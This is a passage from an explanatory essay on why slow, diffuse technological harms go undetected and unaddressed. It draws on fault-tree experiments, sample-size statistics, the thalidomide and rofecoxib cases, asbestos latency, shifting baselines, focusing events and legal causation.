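Other harms appear in neither formula, because they arise when people rearrange their lives around a technology. For example, Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein (1980) explain in *Facts vs. Fears* that the partial protection from dams and levees gives people a false sense of security and encourages them to build on the floodplain. Floods become rarer, but each one does so much more damage that the average yearly loss is higher than before.

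Suppose a town floods every ten years and each flood costs $1 million, for an average loss of $100,000 a year. After the town builds a levee, it floods only every fifty years. By then people have built houses and shops on the low ground, and the flood costs $10 million. The average loss has doubled to $200,000 a year. Engineers who test the levee will find nothing wrong with it, because it holds back as much water as it was designed to.

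*Managing Technological Hazards* compares such flood works with driver training. American high school students who took a driving course had somewhat safer records than those who did not. But if the courses also lead more sixteen-year-olds to start driving, crashes can increase even though each trained driver is a little safer. A researcher who compared only the crash rates of trained and untrained drivers would miss the crashes that come from having more drivers.

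The same limit applies to the clinics that gave up their paper records. A trial in one clinic would show only a nuisance, because patients could go to a nearby clinic that still had paper records.

### Whether people notice what is missing

A gap in a list would matter less if readers noticed it. In 1978, Baruch Fischhoff, Paul Slovic and Sarah Lichtenstein tested whether people notice such gaps, using a fault tree for a car that fails to start. The full tree had six named branches (the battery, the starting system, the fuel system, the ignition system, other engine problems, and mischief such as vandalism) and a seventh for all other problems. The researchers asked college students to imagine 100 delays caused by starting failure and divide them among the branches.

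A group of 93 students saw the full tree. Two smaller groups, of 29 and 26, saw trees from which the researchers had removed three of the named branches. Students who noticed the omission should have moved the missing causes into "all other problems". The researchers later repeated the study with professional mechanics, who had about 15 years' experience on average. Thirteen mechanics saw the full tree and 16 saw a shortened one. Slovic and colleagues give these results:

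| Who, and which branches were missing | "Other" in full tree | "Other" in shortened tree | "Other" if people had fully adjusted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Students: starting, ignition, mischief | 7.8% | 14.0% | 46.8% |
| Students: battery, fuel, other engine | 7.8% | 22.7% | 61.1% |
| Mechanics: starting, ignition, mischief | 6.0% | 21.5% | 44.1% |

People assigned most of the missing share to the branches they could still see. Students who saw the tree without the starting and ignition systems blamed the battery for 43% of delays, compared with 26% among those who saw the full tree. In a second study, people who saw shortened trees also judged starting failure less likely overall. Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein (1985) add in *Behavioral Decision Theory Perspectives on Protective Behavior* that people judged the tree about equally complete whether or not half of the causes were missing.

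The researchers concluded that the mechanics were almost as insensitive to missing branches as the students, but their figures suggest a larger difference. With the same branches missing, the mechanics moved about 41% of the missing share into "other", compared with only 16% for the students. The study included 29 mechanics, so the size of the difference is uncertain.

It is also unclear whether people failed to think of the missing causes. Russo and Kolzow (1994), in *Where Is the Fault in Fault-Trees*, tested three explanations: availability, ambiguity and credibility. Availability means that causes out of sight do not easily come to mind. Ambiguity means that it is unclear which branch a cause belongs to, so someone might count a faulty starter motor as a battery problem. Credibility is how much people trust the tree and whoever drew it. Only availability involves failing to think of a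 cause. A manager who approves a list because a respected team wrote it, for example, might be able to think of what it lacks.

### Quiet causes of death

Even when a harm is on a list, people may still give it too little weight. Lichtenstein, Slovic and colleagues (1978) studied this in *Judged Frequency of Lethal Events*. In one experiment, they asked 74 people, recruited through an advertisement in an Oregon campus newspaper, to estimate how many Americans died each year from each of 41 causes. As a reference point, they told 40 of the participants that motor vehicle accidents killed 50,000 people a year, and the other 34 that electrocution killed 1,000.

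Both groups overestimated rare causes and underestimated common ones. After allowing for this, the researchers found that estimates tended to be too high for dramatic causes, such as tornadoes, floods and homicide, and too low for undramatic ones, such as diabetes, asthma and stroke. In the group that knew the motor vehicle figure, the typical estimate was 863 deaths from floods and 769 from asthma, while the true numbers were 205 and 1,886. For diabetes, the typical estimate was about 2,100 deaths, and the true number was nearly 39,000.

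In a later experiment, the researchers warned 30 students that publicity and vivid memories might mislead them, and asked them to resist this. The warned students did no better than 22 students who got no warning. Adding a reminder about undramatic harms to a team's instructions may therefore achieve little.

The study became a standard example of how newspapers distort people's sense of risk. In *The perception of dramatic risks*, Pachur (2024) reanalyzed its data together with replications from Germany and Switzerland. In all three countries, the media covered dramatic causes of death too much and undramatic ones too little. Only the original American participants reliably showed the same bias in their own estimates, and the combined data favored the conclusion that people have no such bias.

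Pachur's further analyses suggest that people judge how common a cause of death is from the people they know rather than from the news. People who judge this way might still miss a diffuse harm. If a technology kills one in 100,000 of its users each year, few people will know any of the victims.

The study is also weaker evidence about slow harms than it may appear, because dramatic causes of death are not always acute. Relative to other causes of similar frequency, participants overestimated cancer, which often takes decades to develop, and underestimated lightning.

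### How far this applies to expert teams

Participants in these experiments made quick individual estimates about causes that researchers had chosen, and only the mechanics had special expertise. No team drew up its own list. An FMEA team has drawings, records and much more time, and its members can remind each other of what they forget. The fault-tree participants were closer to the position of an executive or regulator who receives a finished list and has to decide whether it is complete. The mechanics' results suggest that experience helps with that task, but that experienced people still miss much of what a list omits.

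A test described by Slovic and colleagues gives another reason to doubt that expertise is enough. Seven internationally known engineers predicted how high an embankment could be before its clay foundation failed. Each gave a range meant to have a 50% chance of containing the true height, and none of the seven ranges did.

They also list six ways in which experts overlook or misjudge paths to disaster, with an example of each. One is slowness to detect chronic, cumulative effects. People had long known that coal-fired power led to accidents among miners, but they were slow to discover what acid rain did to ecosystems. Three of the other examples are acute, including a single fire at the Browns Ferry nuclear plant in Alabama that damaged all five emergency cooling systems. Limited imagination can therefore explain why expert lists are incomplete, but it does not by itself explain why they contain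 more events than slow harms. The starting points of the listing methods explain that better.

Shebl, Franklin and Barber (2012), in *Failure mode and effects analysis outputs*, tested two FMEAs on the use of the antibiotics vancomycin and gentamicin, each carried out by a different team of staff at a British hospital trust. They compared the results with their own observations, the views of other health workers and the trust's incident reports. The teams had described the process of care accurately but missed failures that other staff pointed out. They also did not list omitted doses, the most common problem in the incident reports.

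An omitted dose is an ordinary malfunction that FMEA should catch, and a broader team might have caught it. *Testing Failure Mode and Effect Analysis*, a study of teams in children's hospital care, suggests that including more professions might have improved the assessments. But a correct dose of vancomycin is not a failure, so FMEA does not prompt even a very good team to ask how much all the correct doses together add to antibiotic resistance.

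## Why small and delayed effects escape detection

A safety team that has anticipated a harm still has to find out whether it is happening. The difficulty depends more on how many people would have had the same illness without the technology than on how many people the technology hurts.

### Ten extra cases

Suppose a hair dye causes a rare form of blindness and an energy drink causes heart attacks. Each adds ten cases a year per 100,000 users, so if 80 million people use each product, each harms 8,000 people a year. The only difference is the background rate. In a year, 0.1 in 100,000 people would develop this form of blindness without the dye, and 1,000 in 100,000 would have a heart attack without the drink.

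Among 100,000 users of the dye, doctors would normally see no cases in a year, but they see about ten. If the dye were harmless, the chance of three or more cases would be about 1 in 6,500, so the doctors hardly need a study to know that something is wrong.

If a drink causes 10 extra heart attacks among 100,000 users, the total rises from about 1,000 to about 1,010. But chance alone typically moves this total up or down by about 31, so 1,010 would be an ordinary result for a harmless drink.

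To detect the drink's effect, researchers would have to compare many users with many nonusers. A standard formula gives the number of people they need in each group:

n = (z₁ + z₂)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₂ − p₁)²

Here p₁ is the risk without the product and p₂ is the risk with it. The value of z₁ sets how strict the test is. At 1.96, a harmless product has a 5% chance of appearing to make a difference. The value of z₂ sets the study's power, which is its chance of detecting a real effect. At 0.84, the power is 80%. For the energy drink, p₁ is 0.01 and p₂ is 0.0101:

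n = 7.85 × 0.0199 / 0.0001² ≈ 15.6 million

The same ten extra cases require very different studies at different background rates:

| Cases per 100,000 without the product | Cases per 100,000 with it | People needed in each group |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 10.1 | 80,000 |
| 10 | 20 | 235,000 |
| 100 | 110 | 1.6 million |
| 1,000 | 1,010 | 15.6 million |

The formula is only approximate in the top row, where cases are so few, but the contrast with the bottom row is real.

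Researchers learn almost nothing from a study that is much too small. With 10,000 people in each group, they would have about a 5% chance of finding a statistically significant effect from the energy drink, the same as if it were harmless. About two in five of those significant results would make the drink look protective. The most likely outcome is "no significant difference", which a manufacturer could easily present as evidence of safety.

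Even a study of 31 million people might not settle the question, because the drink raises the risk of a heart attack by only 1%. If its users were slightly older than the nonusers, or smoked slightly more, that could easily make a difference of 1% too. A larger study reduces the error due to chance, but not the error due to differences between the groups. Assigning people to groups at random would deal with those differences, but nobody is going to run a randomized trial of that size.

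Large effects are much easier to find, because the formula for the required sample size divides by the square of the difference between the two risks. If the drink doubled the risk of a heart attack, about 2,300 people in each group would be enough to detect it.

### Thalidomide

The case of the sedative thalidomide resembled that of the hair dye. The German company Chemie Grünenthal introduced the drug in the late 1950s, and doctors also prescribed it for morning sickness. Vargesson (2015), in *Thalidomide‐induced teratogenesis*, estimates that more than 10,000 children were born with severe malformations. In the best-known of these, phocomelia, the long bones of a limb are short or missing, so the hand or foot seems to grow directly from the body. According to Testing Treatments' *Unexpected Bad Effects* (2011), obstetricians began to see a sharp increase in this previously rare condition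 at the start of the 1960s.

According to *Teratology*, a review of research on birth defects, the German scientist Wiedemann published the first warning about the increase in deformities in September 1961. By the end of the year, Widukind Lenz in Germany and William McBride in Australia had independently linked them to thalidomide, and the manufacturer had withdrawn the drug.

Even though the deformity was rare, thalidomide had been on sale for about four years by the time its link to the birth defects was detected. Vargesson reports that people at first either failed to connect the defects with the drug or denied a connection. The link was harder to see because thalidomide damages an embryo only between about 20 and 36 days after fertilization, so a woman who took it later in pregnancy could have a healthy baby.

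Thalidomide probably also caused pregnancy losses that nobody will ever count. Vargesson mentions reports of more miscarriages in those years and thinks many of the damaged embryos were miscarried or stillborn. Miscarriage is common without any drug, so these losses would have been much harder to notice than a deformity that most obstetricians had never seen.

### Rofecoxib

In May 1999, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approved the painkiller rofecoxib, which Merck sold as Vioxx. Merck had developed it to relieve pain with less damage to the stomach than older drugs caused. Topol (2004), in *Failing the Public Health*, reports that more than 80 million people had taken it by September 30, 2004, when Merck withdrew it because it increased heart attacks and strokes. Many of them had arthritis and were at an age when heart attacks are common, so a doctor whose patient had one would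 have had little reason to blame the painkiller.

Merck acted because of a trial run for a different purpose, to test whether rofecoxib prevented polyps in the large bowel. Bresalier, Sandler and colleagues (2005) describe the results in *Cardiovascular Events Associated with Rofecoxib in a Colorectal Adenoma Chemoprevention Trial*. They randomly assigned 2,586 people with a history of polyps to take rofecoxib or a placebo for three years. Committees that did not know who had taken which pill reviewed each suspected heart attack, stroke or other event involving a blood clot.

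| | Rofecoxib | Placebo |
|---|---|---|
| People in the group | 1,287 | 1,299 |
| People with a confirmed clotting event | 46 | 26 |
| Events per 100 patient-years | 1.50 | 0.78 |
| People with a heart attack | 21 | 9 |
| Deaths from all causes | 10 | 10 |

Rofecoxib nearly doubled the risk of a clotting event. The estimated ratio was 1.92, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.19 to 3.11.

The trial was only just large enough to show this. The share of people with an event rose from 2.0% to 3.6%, and the formula gives about 1,700 people in each group for an 80% chance of detecting such a rise. The trial had about 1,300 in each group, so its chance was roughly 70%. If rofecoxib had caused a tenth as many extra events, an 80% chance of detecting them would have required about 125,000 people in each group. That smaller effect would still have meant 1,600 extra events for every million people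 treated for as long as those in the trial.

### Warnings that came before the trial

Merck already had evidence of the danger in 2000 from the VIGOR trial, which compared rofecoxib with an older painkiller, naproxen, in 8,076 people with rheumatoid arthritis. Heart attacks were five times as common in the rofecoxib group. According to *Cardiovascular safety of rofecoxib (Vioxx)* (Langton, Hankey and Eikelboom, 2004), 1.1% of patients on rofecoxib had a heart attack, had a stroke or died, compared with 0.5% on naproxen.

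But VIGOR had no placebo group, so the results could mean that rofecoxib caused heart attacks or that naproxen prevented them. Merck argued that naproxen was protective, and according to Langton and colleagues, regulators in Australia and elsewhere were prepared to accept this.

Jüni and colleagues later tested that explanation in *Risk of cardiovascular events and rofecoxib* (2004), which pooled 18 randomized trials. By the end of 2000, these trials had recorded 52 heart attacks among 20,742 patients, and the risk was 2.3 times as high with rofecoxib as in the comparison groups. The confidence interval was wide (1.22 to 4.33), but chance was an unlikely explanation. They also pooled 11 observational studies, which suggested that naproxen reduced heart attacks by about 14%. If so, a harmless drug would have looked about 1.16 times as risky as naproxen, far below the fivefold difference in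 VIGOR. Jüni and colleagues concluded that Merck should have withdrawn rofecoxib several years earlier.

Bresalier and colleagues, a group of twelve that included five Merck employees, read the earlier evidence differently, citing other pooled trials that had shown no significant difference in risk between rofecoxib and a placebo. There were so few heart attacks in the early trials that analysts could reach different results depending on which trials and outcomes they combined.

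A trial designed to measure heart risk could have resolved this. Topol and two colleagues called for one in August 2001, but Merck never ran it and the FDA never ordered it. Drazen (2005), in *COX-2 Inhibitors*, an editorial in the *New England Journal of Medicine*, criticized manufacturers for responding to the danger signal by testing their drugs for new uses and merely monitoring the heart more closely in those trials. In early September 2004, three weeks before it withdrew rofecoxib, Merck was still assuring Australian doctors in letters that the drug was safe for the heart.

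With rofecoxib, people failed to act on the evidence as much as they failed to measure the harm. The drug roughly doubled the risk of heart attack, so the high background rate did not hide the harm completely, but that rate made the early evidence easy to dispute. Rofecoxib stayed on sale for almost four years after VIGOR was published, whereas thalidomide was withdrawn by its maker about two months after the first published warning. If rofecoxib had raised heart attacks by only 5%, there would probably have been no warning.

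### Counting the victims

Rofecoxib may well have harmed more people than thalidomide did. In *Testimony of David J. Graham, MD, MPH, November 18, 2004*, Graham, an FDA scientist who had studied the drug, gave the US Senate an estimate of 88,000 to 139,000 extra heart attacks and sudden cardiac deaths, based on applying the risks from Merck's trials to American users. He said this was equivalent to two to four airliners crashing every week for five years. His own study of patient records gave a figure of nearly 28,000, which he considered extremely conservative.

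The highest of these figures is about five times the lowest. Drazen also called the number of victims disputed. Even when experts agree that a drug causes heart attacks, they cannot tell from examining a particular patient whether the drug was responsible, so they have to estimate the total from a difference in rates. Thalidomide's victims could be identified one by one, although doctors missed some.

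Graham blamed part of the delay on the FDA's standard of proof. He said the agency treated a drug as safe until someone showed with 95% certainty that it was not. That is a loose description of a significance test, which does not give the probability that a drug is dangerous. But he was right that such a test limits false alarms and can still be likely to miss a real harm, especially in a small study.

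Relaxing the standard would have helped with rofecoxib, where the evidence was already suggestive, but it would help much less with the energy drink. Even if regulators accepted a one in five chance of a false alarm, researchers would need about 5.6 million people in each group.

### What doctors report

After a drug goes on sale, regulators rely partly on voluntary reports from doctors and others who suspect a side effect. Drazen explains that these reports can reveal an increase in a rare event, such as sudden liver failure, but an increase in common events, such as heart attacks or strokes, is much harder to detect. He calls this an "uncomfortable conundrum" because the common events matter more to public health.

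Small and delayed drug effects escape detection partly because somebody has to suspect the drug before making a report. The way analysts search the reports can also hide small effects. *Conducting and interpreting disproportionality analyses derived from spontaneous reporting systems* (Cutroneo, Sartori and colleagues, 2024) describes several methods, including the proportional reporting ratio. This is the share of a drug's reports that mention a particular event, divided by the same share for all other drugs. Analysts commonly treat a ratio as a possible signal only if it is at least 2, so smaller differences can go unflagged.

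Suppose a database contains a million reports, of which 1,000 concern one drug. Liver failure appears in 20 of the drug's reports (2%) and 100 of the others (0.01%), a ratio of about 200. Heart attacks appear in 24 of the drug's reports (2.4%) and 2% of the others. That ratio is 1.2, so the analyst does not investigate further.

Neither ratio measures risk, because the database does not show how many people took the drug or how many side effects went unreported. Cutroneo and colleagues warn against using such ratios to calculate how often a side effect occurs or to prove that a drug caused it. They recommend voluntary reports mainly for finding rare and unexpected reactions, particularly serious ones that drugs often cause.

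In *Characteristics of Topics in Pharmacovigilance in the Netherlands* (1996), Ronald Meyboom and colleagues examined 107 topics that Dutch voluntary reporting had raised. Only 3% were increases in ordinary disease. Nobody knows how many such increases there were, so the figure does not show how many the reporting missed, but it is what one would expect if doctors seldom suspect a drug when a patient develops a common illness. AI incident databases also depend on somebody suspecting the technology.

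The drugs that Graham says he helped to remove from sale fit this pattern. Most caused distinctive conditions such as acute liver failure, damaged heart valves or severe muscle injury. The decongestant phenylpropanolamine was an exception. It caused strokes, which are common, but in young women, who rarely have them. The background rate depends on who is in the study as well as on the disease, so researchers can sometimes make a harm visible by studying people who would otherwise be at low risk. This works only if the technology harms those people too.

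The usual advice for outcomes with high background rates is to use healthcare databases, which record illnesses whether or not a doctor suspects a drug and show how many people took it. Graham's study used the records of Kaiser Permanente, a large Californian health provider. Compared with patients on a rival drug, celecoxib, those on low-dose rofecoxib had 1.5 times the risk of a heart attack or sudden cardiac death, and those on a high dose had 3.7 times.

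The study took nearly three years, and observational studies like it are open to the objection that the groups differed in other ways. Topol writes that whenever researchers published such a study, Merck replied that only randomized trials could settle the question. Drazen agreed that trials were necessary because the groups might not be comparable. The objection was scientifically reasonable, but Merck could have run a trial itself.

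### Harm that takes decades

Delay makes harms harder to detect, and even careful researchers can disagree about how long the delay is. In 2005, Bresalier and colleagues reported that the extra clotting events in the polyp trial became apparent only after 18 months. *Cardiovascular events associated with rofecoxib* (2008), the trial's final analysis, used longer follow-up and found that the relative risk had not changed much over time and that the data were consistent with an early increase. The 2005 paper included 72 people with confirmed events, too few to show reliably when the two groups began to diverge.

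Asbestos diseases take much longer to appear than any trial lasts. In *Disease Latency according to Asbestos Exposure Characteristics*, Huh, Chae and colleagues (2022) studied 1,933 South Koreans whom the government had recognized as asbestos victims. The average time from first exposure to diagnosis was 33.7 years for mesothelioma and 40.1 years for lung cancer. Only six people fell ill within ten years.

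South Korea's use of asbestos peaked in 1992, and the government banned all types of it in 2009. If the averages hold, people first exposed in 1992 would typically develop mesothelioma around 2026 and lung cancer around 2032. For people first exposed in 2009, the dates would be around 2043 and 2049.

The true delays may be longer, because the data include only people whom the government had recognized by 2021. Anyone first exposed in 1992 could appear only if they fell ill within 29 years. Leaving out those who will fall ill later lowers the average delay.

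More people may start using a technology while the illness it causes is still developing. If the number of users doubles every five years and the illness takes thirty years to appear, there will be 64 times as many users when the first ones fall ill as there were at the start. Most of them will have used the technology for less than ten years and will seem healthy, so a survey of current users would be reassuring.

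A long delay also weakens the evidence about who was exposed. Huh and colleagues had to rely on interviews about jobs and homes from decades earlier, which the interviewers checked against old work and residence records. They had few measurements of how much asbestos had been in the air. Half of the lung cancer patients had not worked with asbestos but had lived near a source, such as a mine or a factory. A doctor who did not know where these patients had lived could easily blame their cancer on smoking or bad luck.

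However, the first clue to a hazard is not always a rare disease. Good evidence that asbestos causes lung cancer came several years before good evidence that it causes mesothelioma, although lung cancer is much more common and has other causes.

### When nobody is left to compare

VIGOR was hard to interpret because everyone in it took a painkiller that might affect the heart. A technology that the whole population uses creates the same problem on a larger scale. The sample-size formula requires the risk with exposure and the risk without it, and once everyone is exposed, researchers can observe only the first.

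In *Sick Individuals and Sick Populations* (1985), the epidemiologist Geoffrey Rose argued that if everyone smoked twenty cigarettes a day, studies would lead researchers to conclude that lung cancer was a genetic disease. Smoking would be equally common among people with and without cancer, so it could not explain who fell ill. The researchers would be right that inherited susceptibility explained why some smokers got cancer and others did not, but they would miss the cause of nearly all the cases.

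Comparison becomes difficult even before everyone uses a product. Even with perfect records for an unlimited number of people who consume the energy drink, researchers would need about 7.8 million people who don't, because the smaller group limits how precisely they can measure the difference. A country of 50 million where 2% of people avoid the drink has only one million such people. People who avoid something that nearly everyone else uses are also likely to be unusual in other ways. They may be older, poorer, more religious or more worried about their health.

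Researchers can compare heavy users with light users, but the two groups may have differed from the start. People who spend six hours a day on a social network, for example, may already have been lonelier than those who spend ten minutes. Researchers can also compare the years before and after a technology arrived, but only if somebody collected good data beforehand and little else changed in the meantime.

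The best time to detect a technology's effects is usually while it is still spreading. In their Facebook study, Braghieri, Levy and Makarin compared colleges that had the site with colleges that did not yet have it. That comparison was no longer possible once Facebook had reached all the colleges, and it is never possible if a company releases a product everywhere on the same day.

Comparing users with nonusers can miss a harm that reaches both groups. People without cars still breathed the lead from other people's exhaust. If that exhaust raised the rate of an illness from 1,000 to 1,010 per 100,000 both among people with cars and among people without them, even a very large study comparing the two groups would find no difference. Researchers would have to compare whole towns with different amounts of traffic, and a small effect is harder to detect that way because there are far fewer towns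 than people.

This problem is worst for societal harms. If a technology damages a country's news media or banking system, the damage also affects people who never use the technology. A trial in which some people give up the technology for a month can show how they feel without it, but not what the country would be like if nobody had it.

### Baselines that move

Without an unexposed group, researchers can compare the present with the past, but they must choose which period to use as the baseline. In *Anecdotes and the Shifting Baseline Syndrome of Fisheries* (1995), the fisheries scientist Daniel Pauly argued that each generation in his field takes the fish stocks at the start of their own careers as the baseline. When the next generation begins, stocks have fallen further, but the new scientists treat the lower level as normal.

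If a stock shrinks by 1% a year, a scientist with a thirty-year career sees it decline by about 26%, which she might call worrying but manageable. After three consecutive careers, the stock is down by about 60%. A fourth scientist who wants to restore it to its level when her career began is aiming for about 40% of the original.

Pauly's remedy was to take old anecdotes seriously as data. He mentioned a colleague's grandfather who fished in the Kattegat, between Denmark and Sweden, in the 1920s and was annoyed by the bluefin tuna that got tangled in his mackerel nets. Someone who studied only recent catches would have had no reason to suspect that tuna had been there. The essay illustrates its argument with stories and does not measure how often scientists make this mistake.

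The same can happen with illness and habits. A doctor who began work after childhood asthma became more common may think the higher rate is normal. A nurse who has never used paper records cannot easily judge how a clinic would cope if its computers failed.

Memory can also mislead in the other direction, because older people often remember the past as better than it was. This probably contributed to some of the false alarms about comic books and video games. Figures recorded at the time are more reliable than either generation's memories, but people tend to record what already worries them. The grandfather, for example, had no reason to count his tuna because he had no market for them.

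## Why known slow harms get little attention and have no owner

Detecting a slow harm does not ensure that anyone will act on it, as the long delays over asbestos, benzene and lead showed. This is partly because politicians and the public respond to events, which slow harms lack. Also, when a harm has many small causes, there may be no one responsible for preventing it or legally at fault for it.

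### How an event gets attention

In 1984 the political scientist John Kingdon used the term "focusing event" for a crisis or disaster that calls attention to a problem. He argued that worsening statistics often fail to move policymakers without such a push. Thomas Birkland, in *After Disaster* (1997), made the idea more precise and applied it to earthquakes, hurricanes, oil spills and nuclear accidents. DeLeo, Taylor and colleagues (2021), in *During Disaster*, divide his definition into four tests:

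- The event is sudden and fairly rare.
- It does harm, or reveals harm that may come.
- The harm falls on one place or community.
- Policymakers and the public learn of it at almost the same time.

The *Exxon Valdez* oil spill off Alaska in 1989 passed all four tests. It ended a long deadlock in Congress, which enacted the Oil Pollution Act the next year. Lead from car exhaust passed only the second test. It built up over decades in every city, and health officials had a letter about it well before newspapers covered it. The fourth test may matter more than it seems to, because officials can ignore a private letter more easily than a disaster that voters have just seen on the news.

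Events can get a great deal of attention without leading to action. School shootings in the United States, for example, seldom change policy. A threat can also get attention without fitting Birkland's definition. DeLeo and colleagues judged that COVID-19 clearly met only the second test, since it was global, was not sudden, and was known to officials before the public. Congress still passed eleven laws in response between March and August 2020. DeLeo and colleagues suggest that when cases accumulate within weeks, people come to treat them as a single event.

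Congressional attention to emerging diseases did not simply follow the number of people who fell ill. DeLeo and colleagues compared outbreaks since 1995 with mentions of these diseases in the *Congressional Record*, which reports what members of Congress say in debate. About eight more human cases of bird flu worldwide in a quarter were associated with about a third more entries. Swine flu, which made hundreds of thousands of people ill, had no statistically significant effect. Bird flu spread slowly, but each case looked like the possible start of a catastrophe, and lawmakers used the time to revise liability rules for vaccines. Some slow threats therefore get attention early, especially if people can imagine them ending in sudden disaster.

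### Creeping crises

*Hiding in Plain Sight* (Boin, Ekengren and Rhinard, 2020) uses the term "creeping crisis" for a threat to widely shared values or life-sustaining systems that develops over time and space. Smaller events foreshadow the threat, political and public attention to it varies, and authorities deal with it only partly or not well enough. Its examples include antibiotic resistance, climate change and the build-up of personal data held by companies and governments.

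They place it in an earlier typology, by Paul 't Hart and Boin, that sorts crises by how they start and end:

| | Ends quickly | Ends slowly |
|---|---|---|
| **Starts quickly** | Fast-burning | Long-shadow |
| **Starts slowly** | Cathartic | Slow-burning, or creeping |

The Cuban Missile Crisis was fast-burning. A reactor accident that contaminates farmland for decades would be a long-shadow crisis. Rofecoxib was roughly cathartic, because evidence against the drug built up for years but Merck's withdrawal of it ended new exposure at once. Asbestos was slow-burning, because people kept falling ill long after the bans.

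Because the definition of a creeping crisis requires an inadequate response, it excludes slow threats that authorities deal with in time. A collection of creeping crises would therefore have the same selection problem as the European Environment Agency's case histories. The paper proposes research questions but does not test its answers to them.

One of its suggestions is that when authorities deal effectively with an occasional symptom of a creeping crisis, attention to the underlying threat may fade while the threat continues to grow. Suppose resistant bacteria infect twelve patients in a hospital. Staff isolate the patients, clean the wards and end the outbreak. Reporters leave, but doctors in the area prescribe as many antibiotics as before. Attention to leaded gasoline faded in a similar way once handling rules protected the workers.

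Sometimes a single event draws attention to a slow harm without making the harm much larger. Boin and colleagues say that the Reagan administration began to treat AIDS as a full health crisis only after the film star Rock Hudson died of it in 1985. Dutch experts had warned about organized crime for years before the lawyer Derk Wiersum was murdered outside his Amsterdam home in 2019. Politicians called for a broad response the next day.

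Boin and colleagues also suggest that some officials recognize a problem but hold back because intervening might implicate them. A minister can plausibly say that nobody saw a sudden accident coming, but one who finally acts on a slow harm has to explain why the government waited, and that becomes harder to explain every year.

### How warnings fade

*The Social Amplification of Risk* (Kasperson, Renn and colleagues, 1988) describes how information about a risk changes as it passes through "stations" such as scientists, government agencies, news media, campaign groups and friends. Each station selects some of the information, interprets it, attaches values to it and passes on a stronger or weaker version. People's responses can then affect sales, regulation and even the physical risk.

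The accident at Three Mile Island is their main example of amplification. The radiation released was unlikely to kill anyone, but the accident led to stricter regulation and stronger opposition to nuclear power. Their examples of attenuation, or weakening, are radon gas in homes, smoking, driving without a seat belt, and aflatoxins, cancer-causing substances found in peanut butter. Three of these cause slow harm, but a crash without a seat belt is acute, so slowness cannot be the only reason people pay little attention to a risk.

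Familiarity may be another reason known slow harms get little attention. Kasperson and colleagues argue that people react to an event's "signal value", meaning what they think it implies about the future. A train wreck can kill many people without causing much wider alarm, because people think they understand trains. A small accident in a genetics laboratory may alarm them more, because it suggests that worse could follow. A slow harm can have high signal value too. One of their examples is a report that CFCs are destroying the ozone layer, from which people learn of a new and possibly catastrophic risk.

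Attention to a known risk can weaken before the public hears about it. In 1984 the US Environmental Protection Agency assessed ethylene dibromide, a pesticide used on soil and grain. The agency concentrated on food and groundwater because people were anxious about chemicals in them. It knew that leaded gasoline also released a significant amount of ethylene dibromide into the air, but politicians and journalists heard only about the food and water.

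Kasperson and colleagues did not claim that their framework could predict which risks people would ignore. They also denied that there is any "true" risk separate from how society experiences it. That makes attenuation hard to measure, because a researcher needs some independent estimate of a risk to say that people's response to it is too weak.

In Risk&Regulation's *Special Issue on Close Calls, Near Misses and Early Warnings* (2010), the sociologists Carine Vassy and Robert Dingwall describe "slow-burning mortality crises" that public health agencies missed. One was the heatwave of August 2003, which killed about 15,000 people in France. Some hospital doctors alerted regional health offices, which did not recognize a crisis. Many nursing homes each saw a few more deaths than usual, but nobody added them up. The government acknowledged the surge only after overloaded emergency doctors went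 to the media, and by then it was too late to help.

The harm from a heatwave can be diffuse, even though a heatwave is neither a technology nor especially slow. Suppose 10,000 nursing homes average one death each in an ordinary fortnight and two in a heatwave. A manager who sees two deaths has little reason to worry, because a home that averages one will have two or more in about a quarter of all fortnights. Nationally, however, deaths have risen from 10,000 to 20,000, when chance would typically move the total by about 100. Unlike the extra heart attacks from the imaginary energy drink, this rise would be easy to detect if somebody collected the numbers quickly.

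In France, one institute was notified of each death and another received the cause under seal, but nobody matched the two. England produced weekly figures, but nobody noticed its 1,500 to 2,000 extra deaths until officials re-examined the data in light of what had happened in France.

Vassy and Dingwall found that each country then reformed its records in response to its most recent scandal. France sped up its reporting. England, where the doctor Harold Shipman had murdered at least 200 patients over twenty years, concentrated on making death certificates more accurate. American reforms mainly addressed identity theft. None of these changes was likely to give early warning of the next rise in deaths.

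### Whose fault, and whose job

A lawsuit can force a company to pay attention to a harm, but the victim usually has to prove that this defendant caused this injury. English and American civil courts generally ask whether the injury would have happened without the defendant's conduct, and whether the answer is more likely than not to be correct. When the main evidence is statistical, a simple formula gives the chance that a product caused a particular user's illness:

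probability of causation = (R − 1) / R

R is the risk with the product divided by the risk without it. The chance passes 50% only when R is more than 2, and some American courts have used an R of 2 as a rough threshold. The formula assumes that the user is typical and that the product only adds cases and doesn't bring forward illnesses that would have happened anyway.

| Product and illness | R | Chance that the product caused a user's illness |
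|---|---|---|
| Imaginary hair dye, blindness | 101 | 99% |
| Rofecoxib, clotting event in the polyp trial | 1.92 | 48% |
| Imaginary energy drink, heart attack | 1.01 | 1% |

The dye and the drink each harm 8,000 people a year. A court that applied the threshold mechanically would make the dye's maker compensate all 8,080 users who went blind. It would award nothing to the 808,000 users of the drink who had heart attacks, although the drink caused 8,000 of those heart attacks. The rule is less strict in practice, and a company may prefer to settle. In 2007, Merck agreed to pay $4.85 billion to settle most American claims over rofecoxib.

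Proof is even harder when a harm has many contributors. Suppose 1,000 factories each release a thousandth of the pollution that makes a town ill. Closing any one of them would have left the town almost exactly as ill, so each owner can truthfully say that their factory made no noticeable difference.

Courts have sometimes relaxed the rule. In 1980 the Supreme Court of California let a woman sue makers of DES, a drug her mother had taken in pregnancy, without proving which company had made the pills. The court divided responsibility by market share. In 2002 Britain's House of Lords allowed workers with mesothelioma to claim against employers who had each increased their risk, although nobody could tell whose asbestos had caused the cancer. In both cases, the main difficulty was identifying whose product or workplace had caused the disease. These rulings would not help a user of the energy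 drink, who knows who made it but cannot show that it caused the heart attack.

Regulators can act on the total harm from many sources without proving which source harmed which person, as they did when they phased out leaded gasoline. But someone has to be responsible for that total. An inspector can examine one clinic that has given up its paper records, yet may have no authority to ask what would happen if every clinic did the same.

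Accidents often have an assigned investigator. When a plane crashes in the United States, the National Transportation Safety Board must find the probable cause, whether or not anyone sues, and it can recommend changes. A gradual trend has no single event to trigger an inquiry. Statistical offices and health agencies do study trends, but few have to explain a rise and tell particular organizations what to change. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, one of the better-known bodies that examine a slow harm, reviews evidence without prescribing policy.

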